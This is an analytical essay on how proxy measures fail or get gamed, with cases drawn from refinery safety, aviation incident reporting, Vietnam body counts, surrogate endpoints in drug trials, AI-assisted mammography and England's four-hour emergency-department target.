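The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, also relied on injury rates and concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high. Between 1995 and 2005, it carried out only nine comprehensive inspections of how plants prevented explosions and similar disasters, none of them at a refinery.

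Some of the refinery's accident figures were also incomplete. According to its own safety plan for 2005, staff weren't reporting every incident "in fear of consequences", though nobody measured how many injuries they hid. But BP would have misjudged the danger even with an accurate injury count. Its main mistake was like that of the person who judges wellbeing by hours at the gym. Managers focused on the kind of safety they measured, while they cut the budget and let the equipment deteriorate.

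People at the refinery noticed the danger. Consultants who surveyed it in late 2004 found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and the 2005 plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. The consultants explained that this fear had so little effect because a manager's injury figures counted immediately, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might appear under a later manager. The refinery had had nine managers since 1997. The executives who set its budget worked in London, and the compiled reports they received left out its worst accidents.

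The panel recommended that BP track the condition of its equipment as well as its accidents, for example by counting overdue inspections. Such a count is much more closely related to the risk of an explosion, but it is still a proxy. BP's refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported no overdue inspections of tanks, vessels or safety valves for 2002, although an audit that year had found 207. The refinery may have caught up before it made its count, but the panel doubted the figures.

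### Reporting mistakes in the air

Airlines also have to prevent disasters that are too rare to learn from just by counting them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

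The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to report them to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes a mistake can report it to NASA. Analysts there sometimes phone the sender for details, then remove the sender's name from the report. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and publish some of the anonymous reports in a database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the sender unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

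When the FAA learns of a mistake from another source, such as radar, it can still record a violation. But it normally waives the fine or suspension if the person sent NASA a report within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no other violation in the past five years.

The number of reports isn't a target either. NASA warns that the number can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. If reports of near collisions double, near collisions may have doubled too, or pilots may have become more willing to report them. People use the reports to find out what went wrong. To judge overall safety, they count crashes, which are almost impossible for an airline to conceal.

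Flying has become much safer by that measure. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The figures vary a lot from year to year because there are so few crashes. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted one fatal accident and 72 deaths on board in 2023, then seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths in about 40 million flights in 2024. In 2025, the Air India crash at Ahmedabad and a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 308 people on board the aircraft.

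It is hard to tell how much of the long improvement came from confidential reporting. Over the same decades, airlines got more reliable engines, better training simulators, and devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground or other aircraft. Flying was also becoming safer before 1976. No trial has compared airlines with and without confidential reporting, and the accident record is consistent with a large or small effect.

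The Washington collision also shows that information helps only if somebody acts on it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes, found records of more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when airliners and helicopters came close to each other near that airport. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route before the collision.

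### The body count in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement American commanders could use to measure progress. Their strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, could replace them. Units therefore reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed, and headquarters in Saigon sent the totals to Washington.

Officers often commanded a battalion for only about six months, and a high body count in that time helped their careers. Some units gave soldiers extra leave for kills. Searching the jungle for bodies after a battle could get soldiers killed, so they also had good reason not to count carefully. They guessed, counted the same bodies twice, or reported dead civilians as enemy fighters.

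Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, is a notorious example. The US Army's 9th Infantry Division claimed to have killed nearly 10,900 enemy soldiers but captured only about 750 weapons, or one for every 14 or 15 dead. An internal army inquiry later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. Some guerrillas fought unarmed or hid their weapons, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

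In the 1970s Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 61 per cent of those who replied said that the body count was often inflated. Answering after American troops had left Vietnam may have made them more critical, but the reports they criticised had passed through their own commands.

This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger keeps measures accurate. The soldiers who did the counting were in constant danger, but reporting a false count didn't add to it, while making an accurate one could. Vietnamese civilians bore much of the harm, because a unit could raise its count by killing them, and they had no way to correct the reports. The officials in Washington who used the numbers were safe and had few ways to check them.

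The army counted its own dead far more accurately. The Vietnam memorial in Washington lists about 58,000 of them by name. An officer who invented or concealed an American death would have had to deceive the man's comrades, his family and the army's pay office.

Even an accurate count of enemy dead would have been a poor guide to victory. Pentagon analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by avoiding battle. It could also replace the soldiers it lost. A high count might therefore mean only that the enemy had chosen to fight hard that month.

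### Who can check the count

The table compares how quickly, how often and how visibly each kind of harm occurs, and whether the people who report it are also the people at risk.

| What people need to know | How soon the harm appears | How often it happens | Who can see it | Are the people reporting at risk? | How well the measure worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries at work | At once | Fairly often | Sometimes only the worker | Yes | Bonuses may lead workers to hide injuries |
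| Risk of a refinery explosion | Often after years of neglect | Very rarely | Everyone, but only afterwards | Workers are, distant executives aren't | Injury rates missed it |
| Airline crashes | At once | Very rarely | Everyone | Pilots are | The count is reliable |
| American deaths in Vietnam | At once | Often | Comrades, officials and families | Yes | The count was reliable |
| Enemy deaths in Vietnam | At once | Often | Few people outside the unit | Yes, but not from a false count | Units inflated the count |

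The army counted its own dead much more accurately than the enemy's, even though both kinds of death were immediate and common, so speed and frequency can't explain the gap. The clearest difference is that many people outside the unit could check the American deaths. Five examples that differ in so many other ways can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that danger protects a measure mainly when it leaves evidence that someone independent can examine.

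Being at risk doesn't guarantee honest reporting either. A worker who cuts a hand can hide the injury without making it much worse, and hiding it may save the bonus. By contrast, a pilot loses little by reporting a near miss, and the warning may prevent a crash on a later flight, perhaps one of the pilot's own.

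## Medical treatments: laboratory measures against survival

Deaths in a clinical trial are hard for a drug company to hide because the hospital, the family and the public register all have records of them. Comparing deaths with those in a control group should therefore be a very good test of whether a heart drug works. But deaths take years to accumulate, so many trials measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol, tumour size or the number of irregular heartbeats.

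A **clinical endpoint** is an outcome that matters to patients in itself, such as death, a stroke or loss of sight. A **surrogate endpoint** is a laboratory value or image that a trial uses as a proxy for the clinical endpoint.

Surrogates can save a lot of time. In one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 6 years for 20 per cent of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20 per cent to die (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*).

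Proxy measures can also make trials smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, a 1996 review by Fleming and DeMets, describes a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. Showing an effect on symptoms or deaths could have taken more than 50,000 men, while showing an effect on biopsy results took about a third as many. But about 30 per cent of men over 50 have some prostate cancer and fewer than 3 per cent die of it, so the drug could improve biopsy results without saving anyone.

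### What a surrogate has to predict

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," a phrase other researchers often repeat. For a measure to serve as a surrogate, a treatment's effect on it must predict the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint. It isn't enough that patients with better values on the measure live longer.

Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with no cancer left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Yet the treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients didn't reliably prevent more relapses and deaths.

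To test whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the clinical endpoint, researchers plot each trial as a point with the two effects as its coordinates. If the points lie on a line, R² is 1, and a new trial's surrogate result predicts its clinical result. In the breast cancer trials, R² was 0.03. The trials compared very different treatments, which may have weakened the relationship, but even the top of the confidence interval was only 0.25.

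One reason for the gap is that some patients have milder cancers, which respond better to drugs and are also less likely to return. The severity of the cancer is the hidden factor X in the causal form of Goodhart's law. Another reason is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, those patients may survive as long as the others.

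*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that even a perfect correlation among patients doesn't make a measure a reliable substitute for the outcome. One of its examples is bowel polyps, some of which turn into cancer. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people on a placebo develop a polyp, that 40 of these polyps are dangerous, and that cancer never starts any other way. A drug that prevents 100 harmless polyps reduces the total by a quarter but prevents no cancer. If it also makes the dangerous polyps grow faster, it can increase cancer while still reducing the number of polyps.

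Treatment effects on some surrogates do predict effects on survival. For the type of early breast cancer in which 20 per cent of patients die within 13 years, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 between effects on relapse or death and effects on death alone. This figure comes from eight trials with 21,480 patients, after leaving out one outlying trial.

A surrogate can also stop being valid. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the tumour grows once predicted survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Patients now have more treatments to try after the tumour grows, and newer drugs work in different ways.

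Germany's drug assessment institute accepts a surrogate as proven only if treatments' effects on the surrogate correlate closely with their effects on the final outcome. The lower end of the correlation's confidence interval must be at least 0.85. *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation* (Dawoud, Naci and colleagues, 2021) reports that most agencies have no such threshold. A newer guideline for reporting trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), says that validation should show a strong association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients, and between treatments' effects on the two.

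### CAST: fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. Fleming and DeMets put their risk of dying from heart trouble at almost four times the normal risk for heart attack survivors. In the 1980s, two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, but doctors prescribed them much more widely. Over 200,000 Americans a year were eventually taking drugs of this kind, although nobody had checked whether the drugs prevented deaths.

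The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) set out to do so. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, each patient tried the drugs first, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent entered the main trial. The surrogate had therefore improved in every patient before the trial randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

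After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Heart rhythm problems, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer but also increased deaths.

This looks like a causal failure. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have made no difference to survival. Since the drugs made survival worse, they must also have harmed the heart. They most likely did so by occasionally setting off a far more dangerous rhythm, though the trial couldn't establish the mechanism. Regression to the mean may have exaggerated the initial fall in extra beats, because some patients would have had fewer than usual on the day doctors tested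 them, but it can't explain the higher death rate, because the trial selected the placebo group in the same way.

A doctor could hardly have noticed this. A doctor with 20 such patients would see, on average, 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and one more death among people with heart disease doesn't look suspicious.

The trial revealed the higher death rate among patients on the drugs because an independent board kept comparing the groups. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recounts that the board was surprised to find, when it met on 11 April 1989, that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. By the end of the month, newspapers were carrying warnings. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause rhythm problems.

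Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 review found no evidence that drugs of this kind reduced deaths, yet doctors continued to use them for nearly a decade. It also quotes an estimate that, at the peak of their use, the drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans a year.

Anderson, Pratt and colleagues dispute that estimate in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. They compared sales of the two drugs with national death rates from coronary disease, which fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990. They found no sign of a rise when sales peaked, and concluded that the data easily excluded 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

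If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have killed nearly 10,000 of them in ten months. Many users were healthier than those patients, so the true number may be much lower. But even 10,000 deaths would be only about 2 per cent of the roughly half a million Americans who died of coronary disease each year. Detecting them in national figures would require comparing the death rate with what it would have been without the drugs, which was hard to estimate while other treatments were improving. In CAST, 89 deaths were enough to make that comparison for the trial's own patients.

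### ILLUMINATE: more "good" cholesterol and more deaths

Studies since the 1970s have found that people with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, the "bad" kind, so it raises HDL and lowers LDL. *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management* (Barter, 2009) reports that blocking this protein slowed artery disease in rabbits.

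In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease received a statin, and about half of them also received torcetrapib. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report that after a year on torcetrapib, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72 per cent and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25 per cent. Both changes were expected to lower the risk of heart disease.

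Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after an interim count of 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it, MDedge reported. The typical patient had been in the trial for 550 days of a planned four and a half years. In the final analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58 per cent, with a confidence interval from 14 to 119 per cent.

This is also a causal failure, but in this case there is some evidence of how the harm came about. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) notes that earlier, smaller trials had already shown the rise in blood pressure. But Barter and colleagues couldn't rule out that blocking the protein was itself harmful.

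Later research suggests that raising HDL was a poor aim anyway. In 2012, a large trial of dalcetrapib, a related drug, ended early because the drug raised HDL without preventing heart attacks. The same year, Benjamin Voight and colleagues reported that people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks than other people.

The fall in LDL is more troubling, because LDL is one of the best surrogates in medicine. Dawoud and colleagues cite an analysis in which larger reductions in LDL went with proportionally fewer heart attacks and strokes, but that evidence came from other drugs. Baker and Kramer give a similar example. Statins lower cholesterol and save lives, but hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol and causes more heart disease.

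### ACCORD: lower blood sugar and more deaths

Doctors judge long-term blood sugar in diabetes by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. Each extra percentage point is associated with a 12 to 14 per cent higher risk of death, so some guidelines recommended near-normal levels for selected patients. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) say in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* that little evidence supported this recommendation.

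The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6 per cent, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0 to 7.9 per cent. The groups reached typical levels of 6.4 and 7.5 per cent respectively. After an average of three and a half years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively. The sponsor stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early.

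The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, so a trial that counted only those would have called the treatment a success.

The evidence doesn't support treating ACCORD as a case of extremal Goodhart, in which lowering blood sugar helps up to a point and then raises the risk of death. Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that within the intensive group, the risk of death rose steadily as average HbA1c went from 6 to 9 per cent. Intensive treatment seemed more dangerous than standard treatment only for people whose average stayed above 7 per cent. Few people got down to 6 per cent.

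Riddle and colleagues warn that they planned this analysis after the trial, and that people whose blood sugar resists treatment may already be more ill. Still, the treatment in ACCORD was probably what was extreme, rather than the blood sugar. Doctors changed the intensive group's drugs or doses more than twice as often as the other group's, and dangerously low blood sugar was three times as common, though it probably caused only one death in each group. That makes a causal failure more likely, since the harm would come from how doctors lowered HbA1c, but nobody has identified the cause.

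The result is also less certain than those of CAST and ILLUMINATE. The difference in deaths was barely statistically significant, and ADVANCE, a trial of about 11,000 people published at the same time, lowered HbA1c to a similar level without an increase in deaths.

| Trial | Patients | Effect on the surrogate | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST (encainide and flecainide) | 1,498 | At least 80% fewer extra beats before the main trial | 63 | 26 |
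| ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | HDL up 72%, LDL down 25% | 82 at the interim count | 51 at the interim count |
| ACCORD | 10,251 | HbA1c of 6.4% instead of 7.5% | 257 | 203 |

These trials are famous because the surrogates failed, so they don't show how often surrogates fail. Fleming and DeMets also describe a Scandinavian trial in which the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. A surrogate can also make a drug look less useful than it is. In a 2015 trial, the diabetes drug empagliflozin lowered HbA1c only modestly but reduced deaths by about a third.

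### Cancer drugs and the case for not waiting

The FDA created its accelerated approval pathway in the early 1990s, during the AIDS crisis. Under this pathway, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Europe has similar arrangements.

For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the response rate or progression-free survival. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Progression-free survival is the time until the tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Dawoud and colleagues cite an estimate that using surrogates shortens drug development by about 11 months. Regulators argue that people with advanced cancer may not live another 11 months, and that many would accept a drug whose benefit is uncertain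 over no drug.

How good this argument is depends on how quickly somebody finds out that a drug has failed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drug will save 500 lives a year if it works and cost 250 a year through side effects if it doesn't, and that waiting for survival data would take one year. If p is the chance that it works and T is the number of years it takes to withdraw a bad drug, approving it now saves, on average,

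500p − 250 × T × (1 − p)

lives. If withdrawal takes one year, early approval is worthwhile whenever p is above 33 per cent. If it takes five years, p has to be above 71 per cent.

Kemp and Prasad (2017) report in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* that 55 of the 83 cancer approvals the FDA granted between 2009 and 2014 relied on surrogate measures. For 36 of the 55, nobody had published a study comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on survival across trials. They also cite a study of 36 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. After a typical follow-up of 4.4 years, 5 of the drugs had improved survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the other 13 had unknown effects on survival. Only one of the 18 that failed had clearly improved quality of life.

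A trial that finds no improvement in survival doesn't prove that a drug is useless, because patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their tumours grow, which can hide a real benefit. This switching also makes survival data harder to interpret once a drug is widely available, which is a reason to collect the data sooner.

In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because, with chemotherapy, it delayed tumour growth by 5.9 months. Later trials found more side effects and no improvement in survival or quality of life, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. In a trial of venetoclax for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, the drug delayed the cancer's growth, but patients who took it died sooner than those in the control group.

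Counting deaths protects cancer patients less than it protected the patients in CAST. Many approvals rest on trials with no control group, and when most patients will die of their cancer anyway, nobody can tell which deaths the drug caused. Progression-free survival is also easier to distort than overall survival. If the sickest patients leave a trial because they can't tolerate the drug, the results from the rest will make the drug look more effective than it is. Kemp and Prasad think this may explain why everolimus appeared to delay the growth of breast cancer by 6.5 months without improving survival.

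Surrogates may not even speed up approval. Kemp and Prasad compare two breast cancer drugs from the same company. The company tested TDM-1 on patients whose earlier treatment had failed and measured survival, which took about 42 months. It tested pertuzumab on newly diagnosed patients and measured progression-free survival, a surrogate, which took 40 months. The surrogate saved little time, but it let the company start with a much larger market. Two drugs can't establish a pattern, but access to a larger market is a clear incentive to use surrogates.

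The newer record is better but still mixed. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, yet 29 had received full approval. Dawoud and colleagues explain that this can happen because companies sometimes confirm a result on one surrogate with a result on another.

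Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

Since Congress changed the rules in December 2022, the FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report their progress every six months, and the procedure for withdrawing a drug is quicker. In August 2025 the FDA also proposed that randomised cancer trials should check survival for signs of harm even when approval depends on another measure. These changes address T in the formula but do less about p, because the FDA can still accept an unvalidated surrogate.

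Critics such as Dawoud and colleagues would go further and allow surrogates only in chronic diseases where waiting for the clinical endpoint would take too long. In the meantime, they would let desperate patients have unapproved drugs through special access programmes. They point out that when regulators pressed companies to study heart disease in trials of diabetes drugs, companies kept developing the drugs.

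### Aducanumab and amyloid

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Biogen's drug aducanumab removes some of it. Biogen stopped both of its main trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, but a later analysis suggested that a high dose had slowed mental decline in one trial, though not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval.

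In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval anyway, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Dawoud and colleagues object that an analysis of earlier randomised trials had already found that reducing amyloid had at most a small effect on mental decline. Brain scans also showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40 per cent of patients on the high dose.

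Nobody got a clear answer about whether aducanumab helped patients. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, saying it wanted to focus on other Alzheimer's treatments.

One of those was lecanemab, which also removes amyloid. Its confirmatory trial, with about 1,800 patients, did show a benefit. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for patients on placebo. The FDA gave the drug full approval in July 2023. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points.

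Amyloid therefore has some value as a surrogate, but a large reduction in it seems to bring only a small gain toward the goal of preserving people's minds. Counting deaths would have been little help with either drug, because Alzheimer's damages the mind for years before it kills. A control group was still essential, because both groups in the lecanemab trial got worse on average and no family could have seen that the drug was working.

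### Finding more breast cancers

Screening trials also use surrogate measures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

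The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. It can therefore rise because screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, or because it finds more slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

The published percentages give a rough idea of the mixture. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and the other 26 were found between screenings. A 12 per cent fall brings the 26 down to 23. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, which means about 95 alongside those 23. So the AI group had about 21 more cancers found at screening but only about 3 fewer found between screenings. Some of the other 18 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have been harmless, in which case those women had treatment they didn't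 need.

Interval cancers are a better guide to deaths, because they tend to grow faster and a woman usually finds them herself. A real fall of 12 per cent would be encouraging, but the result is also compatible with no fall. The result still gives some reassurance that AI isn't missing many dangerous cancers, which matters because interim results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

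Neither measure shows whether fewer women will die, and this trial is probably too small to detect a reduction in deaths. If 4 in every 1,000 women would die of breast cancer over the next ten years, there would be about 212 deaths in each group. If AI prevented 5 per cent of those deaths, there would be about 11 fewer, but chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 20.

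## Hospitals: waiting-time targets and published death rates

Governments judge hospitals by waiting times, death rates and repeat admissions. Hospitals can influence these figures because they decide whom to operate on, when to admit people and what to write in the notes. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so nobody can improve the results by picking healthier patients.

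### England's four-hour target

In December 2004 a new rule required English emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 per cent in 2010. The goal was prompt, safe emergency care, and the proxy was the share of patients who left the department within four hours.

Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs, and hospitals faced fines. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that missed the target in any week of 2011/12 had to pay about $300 for each patient who waited past the time limit, compared with the roughly $140 it earned for treating an average patient.

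The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, when the government was already using these waits in its public ratings of hospitals. But Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, list five ways hospitals gamed the emergency targets. Departures clustered at the four-hour mark. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials were measuring waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed.

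Some of these tricks do much more harm than others. Patients who came in a week with extra staff presumably got better care, even if the extra staff left afterwards. Ambulances queuing outside a hospital can't answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a report of a death in such a case. Because a death like that is hard to trace to the target, the danger did little to deter anyone, as with the mechanic who skipped brake tests.

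Patients also remembered longer waits than hospitals recorded. Official figures for 2004/05 showed 96 per cent of patients seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Some may have misjudged the time or counted the wait in the ambulance. Invented numbers tend to favour some digits over others, so Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each recorded wait for signs of falsification. They estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. That check would miss anyone who falsified times carefully, but in 2011/12, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which would be unlikely if changing the records had been easy.

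### How a gamed target saved lives

Gruber and colleagues used the distribution of waiting times to estimate how the four-hour target affected patients, because they had no data from before it began and no exempt hospitals for comparison. In records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, far more patients left just before 240 minutes than just after. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to waits below 180 minutes and above 400, where they assumed the target made no difference, and extended it across the gap to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target.

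The target shortened the average wait by 21 minutes for patients in that range. It shortened the wait by an average of 59 minutes for those who left within four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer.

The target's effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because the target also changed which patients left in the fourth hour. Suppose that without the target, 10,000 patients would leave in the fourth hour, and 2 per cent of them would die within a month. With the target, another 4,000 patients leave in that hour instead of later, and 5 per cent of them would have died within a month without it. If shorter waits don't improve health, 200 patients from each group will die, or 400 of the 14,000. If only 344 die, the target has cut deaths among these patients by 14 per cent.

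Gruber and colleagues estimated a fall of that size, which is about one fewer death for every 250 affected patients. The benefit shrank, and after a year the death rate was 3.1 per cent lower than it would have been.

The estimate is valid only if the patients whom doctors hurried through were typical of those who would have waited longer. If doctors had hurried the healthiest, the death rate would look better even if shorter waits had no benefit. The hurried patients were no younger than expected and no less likely to have come by ambulance. They had slightly more illness on record, which would make the estimate understate the benefit. Doctors also had little chance to choose whom to hurry, because only three or four patients in a typical department were approaching the limit at any one time, and about as many doctors were on duty.

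Doctors met the target partly by admitting people who would otherwise have gone home. Admissions rose by 12 per cent among the affected patients, but the average number of procedures and days in hospital hardly changed. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of these admissions were placeholders, made to end the measured wait. The government still paid for them, and its inpatient payments rose by about 5 per cent.

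To find out whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions were saving lives, the researchers compared groups of patients. People with more dangerous conditions had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger rise in admissions, and their death rate fell more. When the wards were quiet, the target led to more extra admissions than when they were full, but it cut waits by about as much and the death rate fell no further. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that this part of the evidence isn't causal.

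A gamed target can therefore save lives if enough of the responses to it speed up care. A doctor who admits a patient at 3 hours 50 minutes to avoid a fine may be gaming the measure, but the patient still gets tests and a decision an hour earlier. Waiting is dangerous for many emergency patients, so much of what shortens the wait also helps them. The trade news site HealthExec reports that a study of over 5 million patients in England found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission took six to eight hours.

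The estimate leaves out some people whom the target may have harmed, including those whose operations hospitals cancelled and those who waited at home for an ambulance that was stuck in a queue. It is also an average across hospitals, which can hide worse harm at individual ones. At Stafford Hospital, nurses falsified emergency waiting times and patients suffered appalling neglect. A public inquiry under Robert Francis found in 2013 that managers there had put targets and finances ahead of patients.

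Another waiting-time target required a major English hospital to see new eye patients within a set time. The hospital met it by cancelling and postponing follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. Follow-up patients were usually in more danger than new ones because they already had a known eye disease. Bevan and Hood report that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result of the delays. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which rewarding measured work draws effort away from other work.

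Bevan, who documented much of this gaming, still thinks the targets were worthwhile, and argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that they had brought real improvements. The best evidence comes from comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments didn't publish ratings or penalise managers in the same way. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting over 12 months for a planned operation, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

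*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) makes a similar comparison between the UK countries. They had the same target of reaching 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England used it to rank services. The worst English services went from reaching about 40 per cent in time to nearly 70 per cent. Some of the reported improvement was false, because a third of English services had "corrected" times from just over eight minutes to just under.

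### The target in 2026

English hospitals as a whole last met the 95 per cent standard in 2013-14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), performance fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022-23 and rose to 74.9 per cent in 2025-26. Among major emergency departments, the share of patients dealt with in time ranged from 44 to 92 per cent that year.

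The health service has set easier interim targets since 2023. Three of them applied only to March, although waits are usually worst in winter. In March 2026 performance was 77.1 per cent, just short of the 78 per cent required. The next target, 85 per cent by 2028-29, is an average over the whole year.

The national figure also combines major departments, which met the limit for 60.9 per cent of patients in 2025-26, with minor-injury units and specialist clinics, which met it for about 96 per cent. At those rates, major departments must have seen about 60 per cent of patients. If they had seen 51 per cent, the overall figure would have been 78 per cent without any department getting faster. Sending people with sprained ankles to minor-injury units is sensible, but it can raise the average while people with suspected strokes wait just as long.

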